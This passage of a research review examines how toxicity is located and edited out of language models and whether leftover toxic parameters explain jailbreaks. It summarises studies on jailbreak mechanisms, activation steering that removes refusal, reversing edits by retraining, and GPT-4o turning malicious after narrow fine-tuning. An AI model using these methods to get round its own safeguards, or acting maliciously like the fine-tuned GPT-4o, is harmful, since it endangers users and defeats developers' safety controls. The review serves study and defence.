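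High AUCs don't prove that a model could easily become toxic again. The probes read the model's internal states while it wrote a response, and those states contain information about the words already written. A model needs that information to recognise an insult, even if it would never generate one itself. Wehner and Fritz say they can't tell whether DPO eliminated the toxic processing or left it in place and only made the output harmless.

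Their probes also support the objection to relying on one toxic direction. Ten probes, each trained on a different set of 500 responses from the same source, had an average cosine similarity of 0.25. Directions about 75 degrees apart can evidently detect toxicity about equally well, so a neuron may count as toxic under one probe but not another.

### Later studies

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, treat readable toxic directions as a sign that DPO and similar methods make only superficial edits. Readability alone isn't enough to support that conclusion, for the reason just given. Their tests of whether brief retraining brings toxicity back are more relevant.

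Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, looked for toxicity in five models with one to three billion weights. They compared the models' average activations on toxic and neutral prompts, and used gradients as a second way to choose layers. They cite Yang and colleagues but don't repeat the patching test. The strongest signals came from early MLP layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B and TinyLlama, but from layers 19 to 23 in Llama-3.2-3B. In TinyLlama and Llama-3.2-3B, attention showed similar signals at about the same depth as the MLPs.

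A difference in activations may only reflect the different words in the prompts, so it can't show which layers cause toxic output. Beniwal and Singh also edited the layers they had found. Editing the MLPs reduced unsafe responses by 6.4 percentage points in TinyLlama and 5.6 in Llama, but editing attention alone increased them by 4.6 and 3.6. Their classifiers flag violence, privacy violations and other harms as well as hateful language, so these figures measure more than toxicity. They open the paper by claiming that a small fraction of layers governs toxic behaviour, but they also found that toxicity is hard to locate precisely and varies from model to model.

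## Editing toxicity out of a model (2024 to 2026)

Lee and colleagues had proposed updating only the weights that produce toxic text, in the hope of eliminating toxic regions instead of bypassing them. From 2024, several groups tried something close to this. Most calculated a change to the weights directly from the model's activations, without the training that DPO and DINM require. Some groups edited a few directions in the residual stream, while others edited individual neurons, selected rows of a weight matrix, or whole layers.

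### Projecting out toxic directions

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, look for toxicity in a small set of directions at each layer. Their method, first named DeTox and later ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), needs only 500 of the preference pairs that Lee and colleagues generated.

For each pair, they compute one vector for the toxic text and one for the non-toxic text at every layer, and subtract one from the other. Both texts continue the same Wikipedia sentence, so much of the shared subject matter should cancel. They then take out the component along the average non-toxic vector, whose top tokens are punctuation marks and words like "and" and "the". Finally, they apply SVD to the 500 differences and keep the first $k$ directions, $\mathbf{v}_1$ to $\mathbf{v}_k$. They use two directions in GPT-2 medium and ten in larger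 models. The edit is

$$W_{\text{new}} = (I-P)\,W, \qquad P = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{v}_i\mathbf{v}_i^{\top}.$$

Here $W$ is the layer's second MLP matrix, whose columns are the value vectors, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The edit deletes the toxic component of every value vector in the layer, including those whose neurons would not count as toxic. Uppaal and colleagues apply it only to layers from the middle of the network upwards, because lower layers process more basic features of the text.

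At layer 14 of GPT-2, the first direction promotes strong swear words, the second "damn", "kinda" and "stupid", the third "disclaimer" and "Opinion", and the fourth "nation" and "globalization". The paired texts therefore differ in more than toxicity, and an edit that removes too many directions would also delete harmless subject matter. A statistical estimate usually put the number of directions that carry real information at two or three, so some of the ten directions in the larger models may have little to do with toxicity.

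Removing the average vector first is essential. When Uppaal and colleagues skipped this step in GPT-2, toxicity fell to 9.9%, but perplexity tripled and the model wrote nonsense.

### A projection in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions and there is one toxic direction, $\mathbf{u} = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. Then

$$P = \mathbf{u}\mathbf{u}^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}0.36 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.64\end{pmatrix}, \qquad I-P = \begin{pmatrix}0.64 & -0.48\\ -0.48 & 0.36\end{pmatrix}.$$

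Neuron A has the value vector (2, 1). Its dot product with $\mathbf{u}$ is 2, so the edit subtracts $2\mathbf{u}$:

$$(I-P)\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix} - 2\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.8\\-0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

Neuron B's value vector is (−1, −0.5), which points away from toxicity, and the edit changes it to (−0.4, 0.3). In this example, the stored vector for a swear word is (1, 1) and the one for "garden" is (0.8, −0.6). The table shows how strongly each neuron promotes each word at an activation of 1.

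| | Swear word, before | Swear word, after | "Garden", before | "Garden", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 3.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Neuron B | −1.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

After the projection, neuron A multiplies the swear word's weight by 1.2 instead of about 20. The effect on "garden" is unchanged because its stored vector is at right angles to $\mathbf{u}$. But neuron B, which used to lower the swear word's weight, now barely lowers it, because the projection deletes everything along the toxic direction, including whatever opposed toxicity.

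ProFS is also robust to mislabelled data because it ignores the sign of each difference. Swapping the two texts in a pair turns the difference $\mathbf{t}$ into $-\mathbf{t}$, but the SVD directions depend only on the sum of all $\mathbf{t}\mathbf{t}^{\top}$, which stays the same. Uppaal and colleagues mislabelled up to half of the pairs and saw almost no effect on ProFS, whereas DPO made GPT-2 more toxic as the number of wrong labels grew.

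### The claimed link to DPO

Uppaal and colleagues describe ProFS as a cleaned-up version of a single DPO step. They derive this for a simplified model in which the score of a token with stored vector $\mathbf{e}$ is $\mathbf{e}^{\top}W\mathbf{x}$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is a hidden state. For a pair of one-token answers, the first DPO step changes the matrix in proportion to

$$\mathbf{e}_{+}\mathbf{x}_{+}^{\top} - \mathbf{e}_{-}\mathbf{x}_{-}^{\top},$$

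with a plus for the preferred answer and a minus for the rejected one. They assume that the rejected answer's hidden state is a sum of toxic directions, common words, context and noise. The DPO step then removes some toxic information from $W$, but mixes it with everything else. ProFS estimates the toxic directions first and removes only those.

The derivation doesn't quite lead to the ProFS edit. In the formula, the toxic directions belong to the hidden states that $W$ takes as input, so the step changes how the matrix responds to toxic input, whereas ProFS removes those directions from the matrix's output.

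Their measurements support the link more directly. They calculated the actual first-step DPO gradient for the value vectors and found that the toxic directions accounted for much more of it than of a random matrix. The overlap was greater in later layers and increased as they averaged over 8, 32 and 128 pairs, as one would expect if DPO needs data to average out noise.

However, DPO's first training step may not be typical of the rest. Yang and colleagues found that by the end of training, the activation shifts are almost uncorrelated with the toxic direction. A fully trained DPO model may therefore be quite different internally from one edited with ProFS.

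### One subspace for the whole network

Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *GloSS over Toxicity*, argue that toxicity lies in a single set of directions that all layers share. They first used GPT-2 medium to test the older idea of toxic vectors. Multiplying the activations of the toxic neurons by ten increased toxicity sharply, but suppressing them reduced it by less than 0.08. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' patching result.

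They then repeated the ProFS comparison in GPT-2 and read the top tokens of the leading direction at each layer. The tokens were swear words at layers 12 and 14, unrelated words at layers 1 and 2, and punctuation and single letters at layer 24. The layer 24 result is a problem for ProFS, which edits that layer. The results for layers 1 and 2 matter less, because ProFS does not edit those layers and token lists are a poor guide to directions so early in the network.

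The evidence for a shared subspace is weaker. Duan and colleagues ranked the directions from all layers by how many of their top tokens appear on a list of bad words. The top five came from layers 14 to 21 and pointed in nearly the same direction. But this ranking selects directions that promote the same words, and such directions are likely to be similar.

In another test, they added 100 times the toxic direction from layer 14 to the average state at layers 1 and 24, and the top tokens became swear words. The calculation behind the token list makes this almost inevitable. If $E$ is the matrix of stored token vectors, the token scores for the shifted state are

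$$E(\mathbf{x}+100\,\mathbf{d}) = E\mathbf{x} + 100\,E\mathbf{d}.$$

The second term is the same at every layer, and it favours swear words because $\mathbf{d}$ does. With a large enough multiple, any layer would pass this test, even one that never uses the direction.

Their editing method, GloSS (Global Toxic Subspace Suppression), collects candidate directions from the MLP outputs of every layer and keeps those with unusually many top tokens on the bad-word list. It then condenses these into a smaller set, using a technique closely related to SVD, and applies the ProFS projection with the same set in each edited layer. The set has 4 directions in GPT-2 medium, 5 in GPT-J, 21 in OPT-6.7B and 45 in Mistral-7B. (GPT-J and OPT are older open models with six to seven billion weights.)

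The word list screens out harmless topics such as globalization, but it also limits what counts as toxic to obscene vocabulary. Some of the final directions promote "males", "Females" or "biological" alongside obscenities, so the edit might affect medical writing.

### Subspace edits compared with DPO

The table gives the Detoxify score on the challenge prompts, followed by perplexity. ProFS and GloSS used 500 preference pairs, while SFT and DPO used 2,000.

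| Model | Original | SFT | DPO | ProFS | GloSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.480 / 29.70 | 0.398 / 30.50 | 0.363 / 29.86 | 0.268 / 32.50 | 0.208 / 32.31 |
| GPT-J, 6B | 0.453 / 13.24 | 0.429 / 13.18 | 0.437 / 13.96 | 0.374 / 14.53 | 0.283 / 14.52 |
| OPT, 6.7B | 0.465 / 14.67 | 0.434 / 14.04 | 0.453 / 14.37 | 0.435 / 13.83 | 0.352 / 14.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.425 / 7.49 | 0.417 / 7.34 | 0.364 / 7.52 | 0.304 / 7.99 | 0.271 / 7.95 |

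These figures come from Duan and colleagues, who probably copied the DPO and ProFS results from Uppaal and colleagues, since the two sets match to the last digit. Both edits reduced toxicity more than DPO in all four models. They usually raised perplexity, by 9% in GPT-2 and about 6% in Mistral. ProFS lowered Mistral's average accuracy on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning from 64.2% to 63.6% and slightly raised it in GPT-J and OPT. Apart from toxicity, the comparison tests GloSS only on perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is a poor measure of how much knowledge the model retains.

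The DPO baseline is weak, however. It reduced GPT-2's toxicity by 24%, compared with 54% in Lee and colleagues' experiment, which used about three times as many pairs, and 61% in Yang and colleagues'. GloSS reduced it by 57% and ProFS by 44%. In Mistral, DPO reduced toxicity by 62% in Yang and colleagues' experiment, compared with 36% for GloSS and 28% for ProFS. Percentages from different studies are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the edits need less data than DPO and are no more effective than fully trained DPO. ProFS was also less effective than DPO on a version of Mistral that had already been through SFT, reducing toxicity from 33.5% to 26.0%, compared with 24.0% for DPO.

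The edits are certainly cheap. With 500 pairs and GPT-2 medium, ProFS took 16 seconds on one graphics card and DPO took 187.

GloSS's better results than ProFS don't establish that the layers share one toxic subspace. In three of the four models, GloSS deletes more directions than ProFS. In GPT-J it deletes 5 to ProFS's 10 and still does better, which suggests it picks better directions. The word-list filter could explain this, and one could test that by adding the filter to ProFS while keeping separate directions for each layer.

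Duan and colleagues included a control that Lee and colleagues' subtraction experiment lacked. They deleted the same number of random directions at right angles to the toxic ones, and toxicity barely fell or even rose, so the choice of directions matters.

But the directions can't be purely toxic in every layer. Applying the projection to Mistral from layer 2 upwards raised perplexity to 231.7, compared with 9.7 when starting at layer 3. Some of the same directions must be essential to ordinary text in layer 2.

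Both edits also leave much of the toxicity in place. After GloSS, GPT-2's toxicity score is still 43% of the original. Some of the remaining toxicity may come from attention, which neither method edits, or from toxic directions that the search missed.

### Turning neurons down

In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) selected neurons by their response to toxic text, whereas methods that use a probe or token list select them by what they add to the residual stream. They ran 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic Jigsaw comments through each model, counting every output of a linear layer outside attention as a neuron. For each comment, they recorded each neuron's highest response before the non-linear function. They then used AUC to measure how well each neuron's response alone separated toxic from non-toxic comments.

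Their method, AurA, multiplies the response of each neuron with an AUC above 0.5 by

$$\alpha_i = 1 - 2\,(\mathrm{AUC}_i - 0.5).$$

A neuron with an AUC of 0.55 keeps 90% of its response, one with 0.75 keeps half, and a perfect detector, with an AUC of 1, would keep none. The formula has no settings to tune.

They tested seven models on 5,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, most of them milder than those in the challenge subset, and scored the continuations with an open classifier instead of Perspective. The table shows the toxicity score, then perplexity. For the last column, they set the top neurons to zero and tuned the number of neurons for each model.

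| Model | Original | AurA | Top neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | 0.382 / 29.07 | 0.289 / 28.11 | 0.348 / 28.90 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 / 9.00 | 0.180 / 9.52 | 0.346 / 8.99 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 / 7.39 | 0.243 / 7.63 | 0.389 / 7.38 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 / 5.98 | 0.187 / 6.32 | 0.290 / 6.04 |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 / 5.72 | 0.240 / 5.98 | 0.341 / 5.78 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.379 / 5.98 | 0.218 / 7.96 | 0.131 / 7.92 |
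| Mistral-7B | 0.380 / 6.24 | 0.173 / 6.96 | 0.103 / 6.78 |

AurA reduced toxicity by 24% to 54%, and human raters found its continuations about half as toxic on average. It lowered accuracy on common-sense questions by at most 2.4 points. In Llama-2 and Mistral, setting neurons to zero reduced toxicity more than AurA did, though it also lowered Llama-2's accuracy by four points. Suau and colleagues suspect that zeroing worked better in these two models because they use gated MLPs, but leave the question open.

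The AurA paper's main comparison includes DExperts but not DPO. DExperts steers GPT-2 with two additional models, one of them trained on hateful text. It reduced GPT-2 XL's toxicity to 0.321, and AurA reduced it somewhat further.

Damping random neurons in MPT-7B worsened perplexity and left toxicity almost unchanged, so neurons that detect toxic text evidently help produce it. They also contribute to the model's general language ability, since perplexity rose above 1,000 when Suau and colleagues set every neuron with an AUC above 0.5 to zero. AurA can act on all these neurons because it barely changes most of them.

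AurA is nearly the reverse of Lee and colleagues' tenfold scaling. One can store its scaling in the weights by multiplying a neuron's key vector and input bias by $\alpha_i$. Because the bias shrinks along with the key, the neuron keeps the same activation region but fires more weakly. AurA therefore suppresses the neuron itself and doesn't bypass it. Dividing the key and bias by $\alpha_i$ restores the original weights.

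The edit also made the models much worse at predicting toxic text. Perplexity on toxic Jigsaw comments rose by a median of 193, compared with about 2 or less on Wikipedia text. An edited model might therefore be worse at recognising abuse, which would be a problem for companies that use it to moderate comments.

In Falcon-7B-instruct, AurA halved toxicity on average even when a prompt told the model to be toxic. It failed against some prompts that told the model to be unethical and foolish. Suau and colleagues note that the Jigsaw comments they used to select neurons don't necessarily cover those ideas. In *SGM*, Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen (2025) extend the same damping to models that read images as well as text. They report that harmful responses fell from 45.0% to 4.5%, but this mainly measures compliance with harmful requests.

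*Model Surgery* (2024) edits neurons at an earlier point, in the matrix that controls the gates of Llama-2-7B. It adds a multiple of a behaviour probe $\mathbf{w}$ to selected rows of the matrix. If a neuron's gate vector was $\mathbf{a}_i$, the input to its gate becomes

$$\mathbf{x}\cdot(\mathbf{a}_i+\alpha\,\mathbf{w}) = \mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{a}_i + \alpha\,\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{w}.$$

The gate now responds to what the probe detects. Suppose $\mathbf{w}$ points towards polite text, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the gate input used to be 1. An insult with $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{w} = -3$ lowers the input to −0.5, which closes the gate, while a polite sentence with $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{w} = 1$ raises it to 1.5. The method is meant to shift later hidden states away from undesirable regions, so it resembles a bypass built deliberately into the weights. The experiments compare the method with SFT,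 reinforcement learning from human feedback and Ilharco and colleagues' task vectors.

### Editing the layers with the strongest signal

In 2026, Beniwal and Singh proposed two methods that start by selecting layers. One of them, TRNE (Toxicity Reduction via Neuron Editing), changes stored weights. It selects the layers where toxic text produces larger gradients than neutral text. These gradients measure how strongly each layer affects the model's uncertainty about the next token, not its toxicity, so they identify toxic layers indirectly.

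TRNE then averages the activations that enter the layer's output matrix, over toxic texts ($\boldsymbol{\mu}_T$) and over neutral paraphrases of them ($\boldsymbol{\mu}_N$). With $\boldsymbol{\delta} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_T - \boldsymbol{\mu}_N$, the edited MLP matrix turns an input $\mathbf{h}$ into

$$W_{\text{new}}\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{h} - \alpha\,\frac{\boldsymbol{\mu}_T\cdot\mathbf{h}}{\|\boldsymbol{\mu}_T\|^2}\;W\boldsymbol{\delta}.$$

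The fraction is meant to detect toxic inputs. It equals 1 when $\mathbf{h}$ is the average toxic input and 0 when $\mathbf{h}$ is at right angles to it. Beniwal and Singh say that neutral text therefore passes through unchanged.

Neutral text is unlikely to be at right angles to toxic text, however, especially when one is a paraphrase of the other. Uppaal and colleagues found that the average states for toxic and non-toxic text in GPT-2 medium point in almost exactly the same direction. For example, if $\boldsymbol{\mu}_T$ is (10, 1) and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_N$ is (10, 0), the fraction for the average neutral input is 100/101, so it receives about 99% of the correction intended for toxic text. The layer would then subtract roughly the same vector from nearly every input, whether or not it was toxic.

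Two safety classifiers, Llama Guard and PolyGuard, evaluated the results of MLP edits that Beniwal and Singh selected as examples of good, average and bad outcomes.

| Model | Layers edited | Strength $\alpha$ | Unsafe, Llama Guard | Unsafe, PolyGuard | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 2 | 0.4% → 0.0% | 28.2% → 24.8% | 29.9 → 30.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 5 | 2.2% → 1.0% | 37.8% → 32.2% | 22.2 → 24.8 |
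| TinyLlama | 10 | 2 | 4.4% → 3.0% | 44.6% → 29.8% | 17.6 → 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 | 5 | 2.6% → 2.6% | 44.8% → 38.2% | 18.2 → 35.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 | 20 | 2.2% → 0.0% | 39.8% → 0.0% | 22.2 → 9,297 |

Every percentage is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests that each comes from 500 responses. If so, the reported "complete elimination" for Gemma means two fewer toxic responses, and its PolyGuard improvement of 3.4 points could be chance. PolyGuard also gave the unedited Llama-3.2 two different scores, 37.8% and 39.8%. TinyLlama's drop of nearly 15 points is too large to explain by chance. The model in the last row scores perfectly only because it has collapsed and no longer writes coherent text, much as repetitive answers improved DINM's score.

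The two classifiers differ by 25 to 40 points on unedited models, and they sometimes disagree about whether an edit helped. A result from one classifier may therefore not hold under another. Beniwal and Singh attribute the disagreement to PolyGuard penalising evasive answers and refusals.

Their second method, Meow2X, leaves the weights unchanged and scales down the output of selected layers while the model runs. They claim that it consistently reduces toxicity, but the table they cite lists only perplexities, which are noisy. Unedited Gemma's perplexity on one dataset ranges from 7.7 to 32.5 between rows, a larger difference than most of the edits make. They also say a milder variant, which scales each layer according to its contribution, avoids large increases in perplexity, but this variant raised Llama-3.2's perplexity from 13.6 to 139.3.

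Beniwal and Singh leave comparisons of both methods with DPO, ProFS and AurA to future work. Their paper is the most recent attempt to connect where toxicity is located with how well an edit works, but it offers limited evidence for its methods.

### Whether finding toxicity helps to edit it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested, for facts, whether the best place to edit a behaviour is where a model produces it. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find the layers that matter most when a model recalls a fact. The results gave almost no indication of which layer to edit to change that fact.

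For toxicity, the answer seems to depend on what researchers are trying to locate. Choosing the right neurons or directions clearly helps, because random ones did almost nothing in the controls that Suau and colleagues and Duan and colleagues ran. But editing neurons that are strongly linked to toxicity doesn't always reduce it much, as with GPT-2's toxic neurons.

There is much less evidence that choosing a particular layer to edit helps. As measured by PolyGuard, editing the attention layers that Beniwal and Singh had singled out made two models less safe, and DINM worked about equally well on a middle layer and a late one.

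Damping a layer that only processes the insults in a prompt might impair how the model reads them without stopping it from writing its own. Testing layer selection properly would require applying the same edit to each layer in turn and checking whether the highest-scoring layers gave the largest drop in toxicity for the same rise in perplexity. Beniwal and Singh's main results cover only the layers their scores selected.

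### More toxic training data

Most of these methods work best if a model represents toxicity separately from everything else. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether pretraining data affects this separation. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on data with different proportions of toxic text. The toxic direction was less entangled with other features in models trained on more toxic data.

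The models trained on more toxic data were, as expected, more toxic to begin with. But steering their activations at runtime reduced toxicity with less damage to general ability than in models trained on cleaner data. One explanation is that training is less likely to give a rare concept its own direction, so in a model trained on few insults, removing the toxicity direction also removes part of other concepts.

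This complicates the case for filtering toxic text out of pretraining data, at least for a developer who controls how people use the model. Keeping that text is riskier for a developer who releases the weights, because anyone who downloads them can leave the steering out and run a more toxic model than if the data had been filtered.

### Stored edits and removal

Meow2X and SGM act only while the model runs, so switching them off restores the original behaviour. ProFS, GloSS, *Model Surgery* and TRNE change the stored weights, and AurA can too. Someone who downloads only the edited version then gets a less toxic model, but these edits can still be easy to reverse.

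The projections in ProFS and GloSS come closest to removal, because they destroy information. In the two-dimensional example, the value vectors (2, 1) and (2.6, 1.8) both become (0.8, −0.6), so nobody can recover the original from the edited vector. AurA destroys such information only if a neuron is a perfect detector.

A little retraining may be enough to restore the missing information. In GPT-2 medium, ProFS removes two of the 1,024 dimensions from each value vector, which amounts to about 82,000 numbers across ten edited layers. The key vectors are unchanged, so the neurons can still respond to insulting text, and retraining would only need to restore their outputs. Attention, the unedited layers and the stored vectors for swear words also remain, and they still produce some toxic text after the edit. The main experiments on ProFS, GloSS, AurA and TRNE measure the edited model's toxicity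 but do not retrain it on toxic text to see how quickly the behaviour returns.

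## Whether leftover toxicity explains later jailbreaks (2024 to 2026)

Lee and colleagues offered the toxic vectors that DPO left in GPT-2 as a reason why people can jailbreak aligned models. The argument has three steps:

1. Toxic parameters survive safety training.
2. An attack works by making them active again.
3. Removing them would therefore prevent the attack.

The GPT-2 experiments are good evidence that toxic parameters survive DPO. Whether attacks work by reactivating them is a separate question, and the answer may depend on what the attacker can change.

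### Prompts, further training and direct edits

A prompt can change the residual stream that reaches a neuron, but not the neuron's key, bias or value vector. Someone with the weights can set all three directly or shift them gradually through further training.

| How safety fails | What the attacker changes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt | The text the model reads | Reactivation, but only if someone records the toxic neurons' activations |
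| Further training | Any of the weights, through examples | Survival, if the behaviour returns faster than a control model learns it |
| A direct edit | Chosen weights or activations | Survival, and whether the edited parts can produce the behaviour |

To test whether removal prevents an attack, one would have to remove the parameters and then repeat the attack.

Lee and colleagues' tenfold scaling of GPT-2's keys was a direct edit, so it doesn't show that prompts can reactivate toxic neurons.

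In a weak sense, leftover ability explains every jailbreak. A prompt can't change the weights, so they must already have been able to produce whatever the model writes. This would be true even if the toxic neurons stayed inactive. A stronger claim is that jailbreaks reactivate those neurons. If so, when a jailbreak gets a model to write insults it normally withholds, the toxic neurons should fire more than they do without the jailbreak, and holding them at their usual activations should make the jailbreak fail. Nobody seems to have published this test, and researchers have mostly measured refusal instead.

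### Refusal and harm signals during a jailbreak

Zhao, Ke and Huang (2025), in *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons*, come closest to the GPT-2 work in method, because they also examine MLP neurons and interpret them through token lists. They gave 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to two open chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the length of its value vector, then kept the top 2.5% in each layer on harmful requests, leaving out those that also ranked highly on harmless ones. The combined output of these neurons promoted words such as "Impossible", "Cannot" and "Ban" on harmful requests, and words such as "Answer" on harmless ones.

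Zhao and colleagues then added a multiple of the difference between the two outputs to the MLP layers as the model ran. Llama-2 stopped refusing 99% of harmful requests, and with the sign reversed it refused every harmless one. The neurons clearly help control refusal. But they recorded activations only on plain requests, not on jailbreak prompts, so their attack has the same limitation as scaling GPT-2's keys.

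In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) started from Lee and colleagues' result and asked whether different jailbreaks trigger the unsafe regions through different mechanisms. They tried 25 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful requests on four chat models of 7 to 14 billion weights. For each type that worked, they measured how adding the jailbreak changed the residual stream at the end of the request, in a middle layer. They call the average change a jailbreak vector.

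Vectors from very different jailbreaks resembled one another, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. When Ball and colleagues subtracted each vector from the residual stream, on average at most 14% of previously successful jailbreaks still worked, compared with 57% to 71% for a random vector of the same length. Adding a jailbreak vector to a plain harmful request produced a harmful answer in 27% to 93% of cases, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector.

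Jailbreaks therefore share some internal change that affects the outcome, but this change need not involve toxic neurons. Each vector is the difference between a request the model usually refuses and the same request in a form it answers, so it should include any signal that controls refusal.

Ball and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the difference between harmful and harmless questions. Most effective jailbreaks moved the residual stream away from this direction, although the effect was weaker in MPT-7B. The size of the shift didn't predict success. One role-play jailbreak worked 97% of the time on Qwen1.5-14B despite a comparatively small shift. They describe their evidence as correlational.

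Their harmfulness direction may also have measured whether the model was about to refuse. They took it from the last token of the input, and *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* shows that the model's state there mostly reflects upcoming refusal. In one of its experiments, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model should answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No", so the refusal direction produces refusing words without changing the model's judgement of the request.

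The same study used the harmfulness signal to classify prompts that had jailbroken three models. All of these prompts were harmful, so the classifier's accuracy is also the share of these jailbreaks in which the model's internal state still indicated a harmful request.

| Model | Meaningless suffix | Persuasive rewording | Jailbreak template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100% | 41.6% | 100% |
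| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

In most of these groups, the harmfulness signal usually remained after the jailbreak, but the model did not refuse. In more than half of the successful jailbreaks that used persuasive rewording on Llama-2, however, the request no longer registered as harmful.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B before and during the answer, and found a different pattern for each of three attacks.

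| Attack | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | During the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | present | suppressed | both strong |
| Rewording | suppressed | present | both strong |
| Request disguised as code | suppressed | suppressed | both moderate |

The rewording attack is hard for any simple account to explain, because the model complied even though the refusal signal was present. Chua and colleagues conclude from the signals during the answer that the model recognises harmful content as it writes it. But they computed the harm direction for answers by comparing harmful answers with benign ones, so the direction may partly reflect the words already written.

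*JailbreakLens* (2024) tracked refusal token by token and found that the most deceptive jailbreak prompts suppressed it completely. With weaker prompts, a refusal signal sometimes appeared at the start of the answer, then lost its influence immediately or gradually.

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones using a model's internal states. This helps detect jailbreaks but reveals little about how they work, because jailbreak prompts are often unusually worded and a model's states would reflect that wording whether or not the attack worked.

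These studies suggest that jailbreaks mostly work by weakening refusal, by making a request seem harmless, or both. None of them measured toxic neurons, so they provide no evidence that these neurons fire again. Many of the test requests concern crimes that a model can explain in polite language, so toxic neurons might stay inactive even when the jailbreak succeeds. Another limitation is the age of the models, since even Chua and colleagues, writing in 2026, ran their main experiments on models from 2024.

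### Stopping jailbreaks without removing anything

Two studies found that defences can work well against jailbreak prompts without removing the model's harmful abilities.

Zhao and colleagues used the ordinary SFT loss to train the refusal neurons they had found, along with the weights that activate them, on 300 pairs of harmful requests and refusals. The table shows how often four kinds of jailbreak succeeded before and after this training.

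| Attack | Vicuna, before | Vicuna, after | Llama-2, before | Llama-2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 33% | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| Automated rewording | 66% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Template with random search | 95% | 13% | 69% | 1% |
| Role-play | 68% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Vicuna became somewhat less useful. A judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 54.1% of the time, down from 61.5%. Llama-2's rate rose slightly, from 58.6% to 60.0%. The training did not target the weights that produce harmful answers, so the models presumably kept most of their ability to give them.

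Chua and colleagues instead trained models so that the harm and refusal signals appear together. If $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the cosine similarities between the residual stream and the two directions, the loss on a harmful prompt includes

$$\max(0,\, m-p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m-p_{\text{ref}}).$$

Each term is zero once its signal reaches the margin $m$. In an invented example with $m = 0.5$, a role-play prompt has a harm signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1. The first term is 0 and the second is 0.4, so training strengthens the refusal signal. A similar loss applies to the first 32 tokens of the answer, in case the harm signal appears only then.

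This reduced the average success rate of four jailbreaks by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 in Qwen-2.5-7B. An attack that worked half the time would now work about 11% of the time. Some of the improvement could come from another part of the loss, which trains the model on explicit refusals. The method also protects only against attacks made through prompts, and Chua and colleagues exclude attackers who can change the weights.

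Removing a harmful ability may therefore be unnecessary for stopping many prompt attacks, although neither defence blocked all of them. Careless removal could also make a model less safe. In a case study in *NeuroBreak* (2025), which presents a tool for inspecting neurons during jailbreaks, an expert found that some later-layer neurons aligned with harmful content helped sustain refusal by influencing neurons further on. The expert had initially assumed that such neurons work against safety. The finding comes from one user's analysis, but it is plausible because a model has to represent harm to refuse harmful requests. AurA, which damps neurons that detect toxic text, likewise made models much worse at predicting such text.

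### Toxic personas

The argument about leftover toxicity would best fit jailbreaks that make a model write toxic language. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) reports that jailbreak prompts shared online made ChatGPT respond in toxic language even to harmless questions, including one about financial advice. ChatGPT's weights are private, so outside researchers couldn't check which neurons were involved.

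In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked inside GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. (The lead author is not the Wang of the DINM study.) They were studying the effects of further training, specifically why training a model on a narrow bad task can make it malicious in general. For example, after they trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

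They used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's middle-layer activations into 2.1 million features. They selected the 1,000 features whose activations had risen most after the bad training and added each to the residual stream to see whether it made the model malicious. The feature that did this most strongly is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the badly trained models made them less malicious.

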